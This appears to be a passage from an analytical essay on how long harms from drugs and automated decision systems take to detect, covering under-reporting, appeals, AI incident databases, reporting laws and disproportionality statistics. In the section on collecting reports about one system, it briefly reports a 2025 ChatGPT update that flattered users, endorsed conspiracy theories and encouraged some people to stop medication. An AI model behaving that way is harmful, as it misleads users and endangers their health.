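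Better reports probably help, because reviewers can only use the details that a report includes. The studies that Sartori and colleagues reviewed included 1,683 clinical assessments of case reports, of which 225 explained which features of the reports supported the signal. For 68% of the 228 signals in those 225 studies, the support included what happened when a patient stopped or restarted the drug, and for 57% it included the timing of the reaction.

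However, the comparison doesn't show how much time better reports would save. An obvious reaction may be easier for a doctor to describe, and reviewers would probably recognise it quickly anyway. The averages are also a problem because they include every report up to the year before the signal came out. Suppose a drug has three excellent reports, each scoring 0.9. If somebody publishes the signal then, the average is 0.9, but if 17 more reports with the database's usual score of 0.46 arrive first, it drops to 0.53. The slow signal then looks poorly documented even though it began with the same three reports. A fairer test would compare only the first few reports on each drug.

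The serious events on EMA's list for special attention had the same median delay as other events, though their signals rested on slightly fewer reports, a median of 15 instead of 20. But the analysts applied the 2020 version of the list to signals going back to 1986, and EMA itself dates only from 1995. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the list helped once staff began to use it.

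### If every report had arrived in 15 days

Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, tried to estimate how much late reports delayed the detection of signals. They used the FDA's reports from 2002 to 2009 to study six drugs, each paired with one reaction. Three of the six reactions were already on the label at launch. Every three months after launch, they calculated three measures of disproportionality and noted when each first crossed its threshold. They then repeated the calculations as if every late report had arrived 15 days after the patient fell ill.

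| Drug and reaction | On the label at launch? | Months from launch to signal | Months saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosuvastatin, muscle breakdown | Yes | 5–10 | 4–10 |
| Aripiprazole, neuroleptic malignant syndrome | Yes | 2–7 | 0–5 |
| Teriparatide, high blood calcium | Yes | 5–9 | 0–5 |
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | No | 18–23 | 7–14 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | No | 19–24 | 7–14 |
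| Exenatide, pancreatitis | No | 33–44 | 31–41 |

The ranges cover all three measures and the uncertainty from checking only once a quarter. New reactions took longer to produce a signal, and prompt reporting would apparently have saved more time on them. The median time from illness to report was between 173 and 328 days before the FDA issued advisories about these three reactions, and between 16 and 87 days afterwards.

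Slow paperwork probably doesn't account for savings this large. The FDA's 15-day deadline for reporting serious, unexpected reactions starts when the company first hears of a case, but the recalculation starts when the patient fell ill, which may be before any doctor suspected the drug. Of the 328 pancreatitis reports on exenatide, 284 reached the agency in or after the quarter of its first advisory, as did 121 of the 123 reports on varenicline. Many of the doctors may have made the connection only because of the warning, but the recalculation treats them as if they had made it years earlier.

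Hashiguchi and colleagues also seem to have redated only the reports of the reaction in question, which would inflate its share of the early reports and make the recalculated signal appear earlier. They chose the drugs arbitrarily from cases with heavy media coverage, and left out slow reactions such as cancer. Their results do suggest that earlier recognition by doctors could save many months, but we cannot estimate from six examples how many months it would save for other drugs.

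### Drugs approved since 2001

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues avoided the selection problem in the withdrawal studies by starting with all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 (*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, February 2026). They followed the drugs to the end of 2024 and looked for the first safety action on each, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or a safety communication. The FDA took such action on 130 drugs, or 23%.

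A 2007 law gave the agency more power to monitor drugs and require studies after approval. Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action. They estimated that first actions on newer drugs took 40% as long as before, with a 95% range from 15% to 107%. Because the estimate is so imprecise, it is only weak evidence that the law made no difference.

Among drugs on which the FDA acted within five years of approval, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years for older drugs to 1.8 years for newer ones. Both groups had the same five-year window, so shorter follow-up of the newer drugs doesn't explain the fall. But the share of drugs with an action in that window also fell, from 21% to 14%. Based on the published quartiles, about 5% of the older drugs had a first action within two years, compared with about 7% of the newer ones within 1.8 years.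 So some actions probably did come earlier, but much of the fall in the median came from fewer actions in the third, fourth and fifth years.

Among 260 drugs approved after October 2013, safety actions tended to come earlier for those the FDA had required further study of at approval. The studies may have found harms sooner, or the FDA may have required them for drugs it already had concerns about.

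The results depend a good deal on what counts as a safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counts ordinary new label warnings. By this definition, 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 had a safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years.

Researchers testing new detection methods have also had few records of when harms were recognised. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* describes a search of British health records that compared periods when the same patients were and were not taking a drug. Five of the 14 associations it flagged in data from 1997 and 1998 were not yet on the drugs' labels. But it did not flag the link between the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and tendinitis, which was already on the label, until the researchers used data from 2017 and 2018. Tests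 of whether a method gives early warning need to exclude reports that arrived after the regulator confirmed the reaction, since publicity may have prompted them.

Kefala and colleagues supply many of the missing dates. They used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to extract side effects from 17,763 versions of European product information, and recorded when each side effect first appeared. About a quarter were added after the drug went on sale. These dates give a consistent end point for measuring delay, but someone still has to find when the first patient reported the reaction.

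### Where most of the time went

The WHO data suggest that the first report came roughly five or six years after a drug's launch, the third report two years later, and the published signal seven years after that. On these figures, collecting three reports took about as long as recognising what they meant. The time to the first report is probably overstated, because some of the drugs were in use long before VigiBase existed. One signal came out 119 years after the drug's launch. For withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the two stages were also similar in length, with a median of four years from launch to the first report and three from then to withdrawal, although the second figure includes the time regulators spent deciding what to do.

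Most of the time between the first report and the signal seems to have been spent on recognition. In the formula for the invented benefits agency, this means a long processing time, d. If the WHO medians applied there, doubling the complaint rate would cut about one year from the nine years between first report and signal, while halving the processing time would cut three and a half. More complaints would still be useful because the first would also come sooner.

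For the three new reactions that Hashiguchi and colleagues studied, however, the FDA issued its first advisories 20 to 30 months after launch, within about three months of the first statistical signal. The exenatide advisory came before any of the three measures had crossed its threshold. Label changes followed two to five months after the advisories. For these widely publicised drugs, nearly all the delay came before the FDA's warning, while reports were still scarce.

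## What people report and what goes unreported

Reports are scarce mainly because most harms go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions among a group of patients, then checked how many had reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

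The searches probably found some reactions that neither the doctor nor the patient had linked to a drug. So in the formula for the invented benefits agency, the 6% reported is closer to q × r, the chance that somebody both notices an error and reports it, than to r alone. We guessed 0.5% for the agency, which gave an average wait of 120 days and 600 wrong decisions. At 6%, the wait would be ten days, with 50 wrong decisions. At 2%, near the bottom of the range for drugs, it would be 30 days, with 150 wrong decisions. If our guess is roughly right, an agency would gain a lot from a complaints system that worked only as well as drug reporting does.

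The evidence is mixed on whether people report serious harms more reliably. In general practice, median under-reporting was 95% for all drug reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious reactions. Reporting rates also vary widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of the cases had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 58 of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Multiplying the number of reports by 17, to correct for a typical 94% loss, would underestimate the Canadian cases by about a third and overestimate the Australian ones twelvefold.

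### Why doctors and patients stay silent

Inman's 1976 list of doctors' reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions became known as the seven deadly sins. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. Ignorance, which includes failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing how to report one, and believing that only serious reactions count, appeared in 86% of the studies. Lethargy, which covers lack of time, forgetting and putting it off, appeared in 85%. Complacency (the belief that any drug on the market must be safe) and the fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion each appeared in a little under half.

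These percentages count studies, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to ask. Only six studies mentioned the lack of response to earlier reports, but in those six an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason, not far below the 33% for lethargy. A third of the studies mentioned that reporting forms were unavailable, and in those an average of 37% gave that reason, about the same as for ignorance. Supplying a form and answering the people who fill it in may therefore matter more than the ranking suggests. The effects may also last longer than those of training, which raised reporting in several studies before the improvement faded.

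This evidence comes mostly from questionnaires, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not reply. Doctors who never get round to reporting a reaction may also not answer a survey about it.

A newer review, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), found worries about blame, legal trouble, reputation or confidentiality in 30 of 44 studies. García-Abeijon and colleagues had found fear of a lawsuit in only 29% of studies, but that is a narrower category. A caseworker who has approved a model's wrong refusals for months has much the same reason not to report them.

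Much less research exists on patients. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies. Ignorance was again the most common reason for not reporting, and in some studies most patients gave it. In all three studies that found a link with education, better educated people were more likely to report. Single studies also linked reporting, or the intention to report, with higher income and living in a city.

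If the same holds for complaints about automated decisions, faults that mostly affect poor or less educated people will take longer to find. The agency may also conclude from its complaints that it serves these people better than others.

### Appeals against refusals

For automated decisions, the nearest equivalent to a spontaneous report is an appeal. Few people appeal, even though they have a stronger motive than people who could report a side effect, since an appeal may get them what the institution refused them.

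Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. Plans must approve certain treatments in advance, which is known as prior authorization. Insurers received nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

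It is tempting to conclude that about four in five refusals were wrong. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to help with an appeal that looks winnable, and a patient who suspects that the insurer was right may drop the matter. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal, of which 93 succeeded and 22 failed. The other 885 could contain any number of errors:

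| Share of the 885 unappealed refusals that were wrong | Error rate among all 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 81%, as among those appealed | 81% |
| All | 98% |

Every row fits the published figures equally well. The true figure could be below or above 81%. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make it lower. But someone refused because of an obscure fault may not see anything to appeal against, while a missing signature is easy to spot and correct.

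Even the 9% is not a firm minimum. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the original refusal was arguably correct. But some of the 22 failed appeals may have deserved to succeed, especially if the reviewer applied the same mistaken rule. To find the error rate among people who never appealed, somebody would have to recheck a random sample of their refusals.

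US insurers now have to publish their own approval and denial rates, and the first data, covering 2025, went online on 31 March 2026, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026). KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) calculates from these data that 67% of appealed refusals were overturned in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in privately managed Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The new data do not continue the earlier series, so the fall from 81% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may come entirely from the change of source.

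Appeals could reveal a fault quickly. If people appealed 11.5% of the benefits agency's wrong refusals, the third appeal would arrive after an average of 26 errors, or about five days. But a reviewer can decide an appeal correctly without asking what caused the refusal, much as the agency's caseworker did in April. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals in 2024, more than 1,000 a day. Among that many, three with the same cause would be easy to miss unless someone sorted them by reason. Outsiders can't do this sorting because, as KFF points out, the published totals for 2025 don't even show which services the insurers refused.

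### What AI incident databases record

Several organisations collect accounts of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers AI-related news from around the world. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that the AI Incident Database captures incidents that reached the media, so it contains too few minor events and too many prominent ones. A wrongly refused claim that only the claimant knows about is unlikely to be included. A single entry about a large public system may represent thousands of wrong decisions.

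Self-driving cars allow a rare test of how well such a database tracks events, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's 75 entries on autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. On average, 170 days passed between an incident and the report of it.

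The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Delay therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the mismatch.

They also used each series to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible, is therefore

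(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents at all in 46 of the 85 months and the state had collisions in every one. In the remaining 39 months the classifications agreed 13 times, compared with about eight by chance. That is a little better, but a regulator could hardly rely on it.

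The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the database, because some of the mismatch seems to come from counting different things. The database appears to include Tesla crashes, in which a human was supposed to be supervising, and a few incidents outside California. The state's reports would generally leave both out. The period given for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, also contains 74 months, not 85. Fixing these problems probably wouldn't turn a correlation of 0.123 into a strong one.

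For deepfakes, meaning fake images, audio or video of real people, Abraham and colleagues report a median delay of one day for incidents after 2021. The contrast with 170 days is smaller than it looks, because 170 days is a mean, and a few incidents that surface years later can raise a mean greatly. If the delay curve for autonomous vehicles is log-normal, as Abraham and colleagues suggest, its parameters imply a median of about 17 days. Deepfakes still reach the news faster, as one would expect when the harmful thing is a public video or a fraud that the victim soon discovers.

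Both figures measure media delay, the time from a single event to a report about it, rather than detection lag. If a newspaper had reported on 2 June that the benefits agency had refused a claimant the day before, the media delay would be one day. The fault would already be three months old, and the agency would not recognise it until October. An institution can also detect a failure before the press reports it. Uber stopped its autonomous driving at once after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and would have done so however long the papers had taken to print the story. The averages also include only events that journalists eventually find, so right truncation shortens them as it does other estimates of lag.

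### Collecting reports about one system

Incident databases gather stories about every kind of AI, which makes it hard to see a pattern in the behaviour of any one system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports about one named system instead. Anyone the system affects could report an experience that seemed wrong to them. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act if a pattern emerged. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government body or a charity.

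Dai and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. A non-profit organisation invites all applicants to send in some demographic details and say whether they suspect discrimination. If the reports show that the bank is refusing financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate, the organisation starts gathering evidence for a legal case. This differs from a bug bounty, where a company pays people to find individual flaws and fixes them one at a time. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use for AI that meets their definition, but they count the US system for reporting vaccine reactions as a working example from outside the field.

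Dai and colleagues begin with a case in which people exposed a problem without a formal reporting scheme. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medicines. The company withdrew the update about a week later. Users could easily see and share the bad answers, and many were funny or alarming enough to spread. Dai and colleagues note that a serious flaw affecting a small group of people may be hard to see, hard to share and unlikely to attract attention.

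A reporting scheme of this kind would raise r in the formula for detection lag, because people would know where to report, and should reduce the processing time, d, because somebody would have the job of reading the reports together. Applicants would not have to prove anything or know that an algorithm was to blame, but they would have to suspect that something was wrong. The scheme would therefore do little to change q when a polite letter of refusal gives no grounds for suspicion.

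In the loan example, the result also depends on who chooses to report. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 200 people in each of two groups of 10,000 applicants. If 10% of the people wronged in the first group report it and 4% in the second, the organisation receives 20 reports from the first group and eight from the second. It could easily conclude that the bank treats the first group two and a half times as badly. Given what Costa and colleagues found about education, the group that reports less may well be the one with fewer advantages. The reports would still be a good reason to ask the bank for its records, which would show whether it treats the two groups differently.

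### Legal duties to report

The broadest legal duty to report AI incidents is in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those that decide on jobs, credit and public benefits. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to a national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system and identifies such an incident must tell the provider and the authorities immediately.

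The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect on these decisions in December 2026.

Two American state laws require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In California, these incidents include the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, if either injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law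 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

| Law | Who reports | Time limit | When the clock starts | Does it cover an ordinary wrongful refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, shorter for the gravest cases | When the provider or user becomes aware of the incident | Usually not |
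| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | When the developer discovers the incident | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident | No |

The European entry uses the word "usually" because the definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A model that refused people credit because of their ethnic origin would probably qualify. The benefits agency's model mishandles irregular earnings regardless of who the claimant is, so it probably would not qualify unless the loss of income seriously damaged someone's health. The California and New York laws would not cover the agency's refusal even if it had used a frontier model.

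A reporting deadline that starts when an institution becomes aware of an error cannot shorten the time it takes to become aware. Under a 15-day rule, the agency's manager would still have recognised the fault in October and would have sent a report by early November, so the detection lag would still have been seven months. Such a rule may also give an institution a reason not to look for errors, since one that never checks its refusals will have nothing to report. People could also dispute whether the agency became aware in June, when the charity's complaint arrived. US medical device makers also report under deadlines that start at awareness.

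California's ten-day limit for reporting autonomous vehicle collisions starts at the collision. That works because a collision is hard to miss, whereas a model can wrongly refuse someone without any comparably obvious event. The part of the AI Act that could shorten detection lag is a separate duty on providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, but that duty also depends on the postponed high-risk rules.

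### Systems missing from official lists

People can monitor a system or invite reports about it only if they know it is in use. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to make a yearly list of every high-risk automated decision system in state agencies. The law covers systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on education, jobs or criminal justice. For the first list, the department asked 204 agencies. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

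A year later, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems. The corrections department uses three of them to assess prisoners and people on parole. The state university system uses one to watch for cheating in exams and another to detect AI-written essays, and the employment department uses one to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The corrections and employment departments had both replied to the first survey.

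Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, a June 2026 article for the news site CalMatters, that the corrections department had used one of these systems, COMPAS, for at least a decade. Johnson also writes that a fraud detection system at the employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

Staff at the corrections department knew that they used COMPAS, since state regulations required it. Whoever filled in the survey probably either did not think it met the legal definition or did not ask the people who would have known. An institution can therefore lack knowledge that many of its employees have, and its central office cannot arrange checks on a system that is missing from its list.

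The second list may well be incomplete too. The technology department interviewed only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of these agencies then withdrew their entries, which included traffic research software and a tool for analysing bills, and the department agreed. The department could therefore use the interviews to remove systems that didn't belong on the list, but not to find systems at the 165 agencies that had answered "none". For the same reason, the interviews can't explain the rise from zero to six, although Johnson says the department believes closer questioning caused it. To estimate how many systems are missing, the department could pick some of the 165 agencies at random and inspect their software and contracts.

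A place on the list also doesn't ensure that complaints reach the right people. The corrections department uses a program to score each prisoner's risk of reoffending from 1 to 5, based on criminal record, age and sex, and prisoners with the highest score cannot join certain community re-entry programmes. According to the California Department of Technology, prisoners who want to contest an automated score must write to the county that supplied their criminal history, because the corrections department cannot change the score. This makes sense if a conviction is wrong, but if the fault were in the scoring program, the appeals would go to many different county offices, none of which runs it.

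## Finding a faulty system by comparing reports

An office that holds complaints about many systems can look for a faulty one without knowing how many decisions each system made. Its staff can use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) says that a few drug safety organisations began to screen their databases this way in the late 1990s, and that many now do.

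### The two-by-two table

Suppose an ombudsman has 2,000 complaints about automated decisions. Of these, 100 are about one benefits system, and in 12 of those the claimant says the system ignored evidence of income. The other 1,900 are about other systems, and in 40 of those the claimant says the same.

| | Ignored income evidence | Any other complaint | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This system | 12 (a) | 88 (b) | 100 |
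| All other systems | 40 (c) | 1,860 (d) | 1,900 |
| Total | 52 | 1,948 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 12%/2.1% = 5.7

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it compares 12 to 88 with 40 to 1,860:

ROR = ad/bc = 6.3

Its 95% confidence interval, in the form given by *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), is

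exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

which here runs from 3.2 to 12.5. More than two thirds of the sum under the square root comes from 1/12, so the interval is wide mainly because there are only 12 complaints of this kind about the system.

The information component (IC) starts from the number of complaints we would expect if every system drew the same mix of complaints. Ignored income evidence accounts for 52 of the 2,000 complaints, so we would expect 100 × 52/2,000 = 2.6 among the 100 on this system. The observed number is 4.6 times as high. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) warns that this simple ratio varies a lot by chance when counts are small. For example, if the ombudsman had a single complaint about another system, and it concerned ignored income evidence, that system's ratio would be nearly 40.

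The IC reduces this problem by adding a half to both numbers before taking the logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂[(observed + ½)/(expected + ½)] = log₂(12.5/3.1) = 2.0

Zero means that the complaint is as common as expected, and each additional unit means a doubling, so 2.0 means it is four times as common as expected. The extra halves barely matter for 12 complaints, but they cut the ratio for the single complaint from nearly 40 to about 3. The 95% interval for the system with the single complaint extends far below zero, while the interval for the benefits system runs from about 1.1 to 2.7.

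*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the usual thresholds. One rule requires a PRR of at least 2, a chi-square statistic of at least 4 and at least three reports. Another requires a confidence interval entirely above 1 and at least three or five reports. For the IC, the whole interval should be above zero. The benefits system meets all of these thresholds. It would fail the stricter test in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, which counted only drugs with more than 100 reports of rhabdomyolysis, a severe muscle breakdown. Such a rule avoids chance findings but would be poor at catching problems early.

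If complaints kept arriving in the same proportions, the PRR and the ROR would pass their thresholds at the third complaint about ignored evidence, when the system had about 25 complaints in all. The IC would pass its threshold at the fourth, so k in the formula for detection lag would be three or four. Nobody has to recheck the complaints to reach these thresholds, because complaints about the other systems show how often people make this complaint, rightly or wrongly.

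### What the ratio doesn't measure

Comparing shares cancels out some differences in reporting. If people were twice as likely to complain about everything this system does, it would have 24 relevant complaints out of 200, and the PRR would still be 5.7. If people were twice as likely to complain about any system ignoring evidence, a and c would both double and the ROR would still be 6.3. Neither ratio corrects for people being especially likely to complain about this fault in this system.

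None of the three measures estimates risk, so a system that is good in every other way can look faulty. Suppose the benefits system made 100,000 decisions and the others made 300,000 between them. People complained about ignored evidence 12 times per 100,000 decisions by the benefits system and 13 times per 100,000 by the others, so it did slightly better on this point. Its PRR is high because people rarely complained about anything else, with 88 other complaints per 100,000 decisions against 620 for the other systems.

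The ratio also doesn't show whether the system caused the problem, since claimants may have sent unreadable documents. It doesn't show how many people were harmed, either. If all 12 complaints are right, they could represent 200 wrong decisions at the 6% reporting rate typical of drug reactions, or 2,400 at the 0.5% we guessed for the benefits agency. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore distinguishes a signal of disproportionate reporting, which is only a number, from a signal in the full sense, which requires somebody to check that the problem is new and read the reports.

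A low ratio doesn't show that a product is safe either. The WHO database has 31 reports of sensitivity to light in patients taking the asthma drug montelukast, when one would expect 37. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports. According to Fusaroli and colleagues, these came from eight countries, and montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 reports. In four patients the reaction cleared up when they stopped the drug, and in two of those it came back when they took it again. Rerunning one refused claim with and without the income evidence could be just as persuasive for a decision system.

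The centre has built some of this into its screening. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a score that combines disproportionality with how complete, recent and geographically widespread the reports are, and whether they include a written account.

### How the same table can mislead

Small changes to the ombudsman's table can create a high ratio or hide one:

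| Situation | This system | Compared with | PRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original table | 12 of 100 | 40 of 1,900 | 5.7 |
| Before a newspaper story about the system | 2 of 90 | 40 of 1,900 | 1.1 |
| After a scandal about another system | 12 of 100 | 440 of 2,400 | 0.7 |
| Staff file nine of the 12 complaints under other headings | 3 of 100 | 40 of 1,900 | 1.4 |
| Comparison limited to self-employed claimants | 12 of 100 | 36 of 300 | 1.0 |
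| Every system has the same fault | 12 of 100 | 228 of 1,900 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the system looks ordinary until a newspaper reports that it ignores payslips. Ten readers then make the same complaint, which produces the original table. Something similar happened with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Up to 1998, the WHO database held one report linking it with autism. After fraudulent findings of a link were published, 42 reports arrived in 1999, compared with an expected 0.4. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest looking at how the ratio changes around the dates of warnings and lawsuits. A jump after a news story doesn't prove that the complaints are wrong, though, since people may have learned from the story why their claims had failed.

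Publicity about one product can also hide a fault in another, an effect called masking. In the third row, a scandal brings in 500 complaints about a different system, 400 of them about ignored income evidence. This raises the expected number of such complaints, so the benefits system now has fewer than expected. Masking appears to have hidden a link between the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis. Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are an established cause of the condition and account for 43% of the reports of it. Venlafaxine didn't stand out until 2010 when the statin reports were included, but it stood out seven years earlier when they were excluded, with 14 reports against 6 expected.

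Miscoding can split one problem into several that are each too small to notice. If the ombudsman's staff file most of the 12 complaints under "wrong amount" or "missing document", only three remain under the right heading. Widening the category sometimes helps. The cancer treatment tisagenlecleucel had three reports of "respiratory tract infection" when two were expected, but 659 reports of infections of all kinds when 304 were expected. A wide category can also hide the problem. Reports of nerve damage with the drug efalizumab were unremarkable under general headings, but one specific form, demyelinating polyneuropathy, had ten reports when two were expected. Analysts may need to try categories of several sizes, which makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance.

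In the fifth row, the system handles only self-employed people, whose income is harder to document. The ombudsman's other complaints include 300 from self-employed people, and 36 of those are about ignored evidence, the same 12% as for this system. The original comparison mixed them with 1,600 complaints from employees, of which only four were about ignored evidence. A real example is insulin, which has 167 reports of ischemic stroke against 114 expected, but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that mention diabetes as the reason for treatment, insulin has 81 against 166 expected.

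A comparison between systems cannot reveal a fault they all share, as in the last row. If every agency buys its income check from the same supplier, 12% of complaints about every system may be about ignored evidence. A PRR of 1 then means only that this system is no worse than the others. If the fault is new, the ombudsman could compare this year's complaints with last year's. If only some agencies use the supplier, the ombudsman could treat all of that supplier's customers as one system, but the reports would have to name each system's supplier.

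The calculations also assume that reports are independent. Docetaxel, a cancer drug, has 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, where one would expect 101. Nearly all of these list the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress, and probably come from a single lawsuit. Excluding the reports that list all seven leaves 67, where one would expect 97. A law firm that sent the ombudsman ten copies of one letter could inflate the number of complaints in the same way.

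Corrections can introduce new errors. Reports of heart failure with the cancer drug pembrolizumab, which is known to damage the heart, are more than twice as common as expected, but the excess disappears if analysts keep only serious cases. Reports on cancer patients tend to count as serious whatever the reaction, so this filter keeps many pembrolizumab reports unrelated to heart failure while discarding reports of minor reactions to other drugs. An ombudsman who looked only at complaints that had reached a court might make a similar mistake.

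### Whether the statistics would have found drug harms sooner

Researchers have tested these methods by running them on old reports and comparing the dates of the flags with the dates regulators acted. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covers 191 medicines from September 2003 to March 2007, when regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the medicines' product information. The PRR flagged 217 of these reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before ordinary monitoring did. It flagged 79 later and did not flag the other 109 during the study.

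The average of 2.45 years excludes the 188 reactions for which the PRR did not help. If regulators had used the PRR alongside their usual methods and gained no time on those reactions, the average gain would have been about 1.3 years. The investigators found a clear explanation for 111 of the 188 failures. They concluded that statistical screening should supplement ordinary monitoring.

The method also produced 1,561 flags that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction caught early. Some of the rest may have been real reactions that regulators had not yet recognised by 2007, so they weren't all necessarily false alarms. The extra work seems worthwhile, since it comes to roughly three evaluations for each year gained on a medically important reaction. Evaluating a flag might take even less work for automated decisions, because someone with access to the logs could open the 12 files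 and see whether the system had used the income evidence.

*Early Detection of Pharmacovigilance Signals with Automated Methods* (Ahmed, Thiessard and colleagues, 2012) compared five methods, run month by month on the French database from 1996 to mid-2002, with 243 investigations that the French drug safety committee had opened. The best method found 87% of the problems that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the committee began to investigate. For problems with three reports or fewer, a careful reader may do better than any statistical method.

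They set the method to a false discovery rate of 5%, so that on average about one flag in 20 would be a chance pattern. Screening needs this kind of control because it involves so many comparisons. An ombudsman who checked 20 systems for 50 kinds of complaint would make 1,000 comparisons, and could get about 25 false flags if chance alone passed the threshold 2.5% of the time. But a low false discovery rate doesn't protect against publicity or a poor comparison group, which produce real patterns for reasons other than a faulty system.

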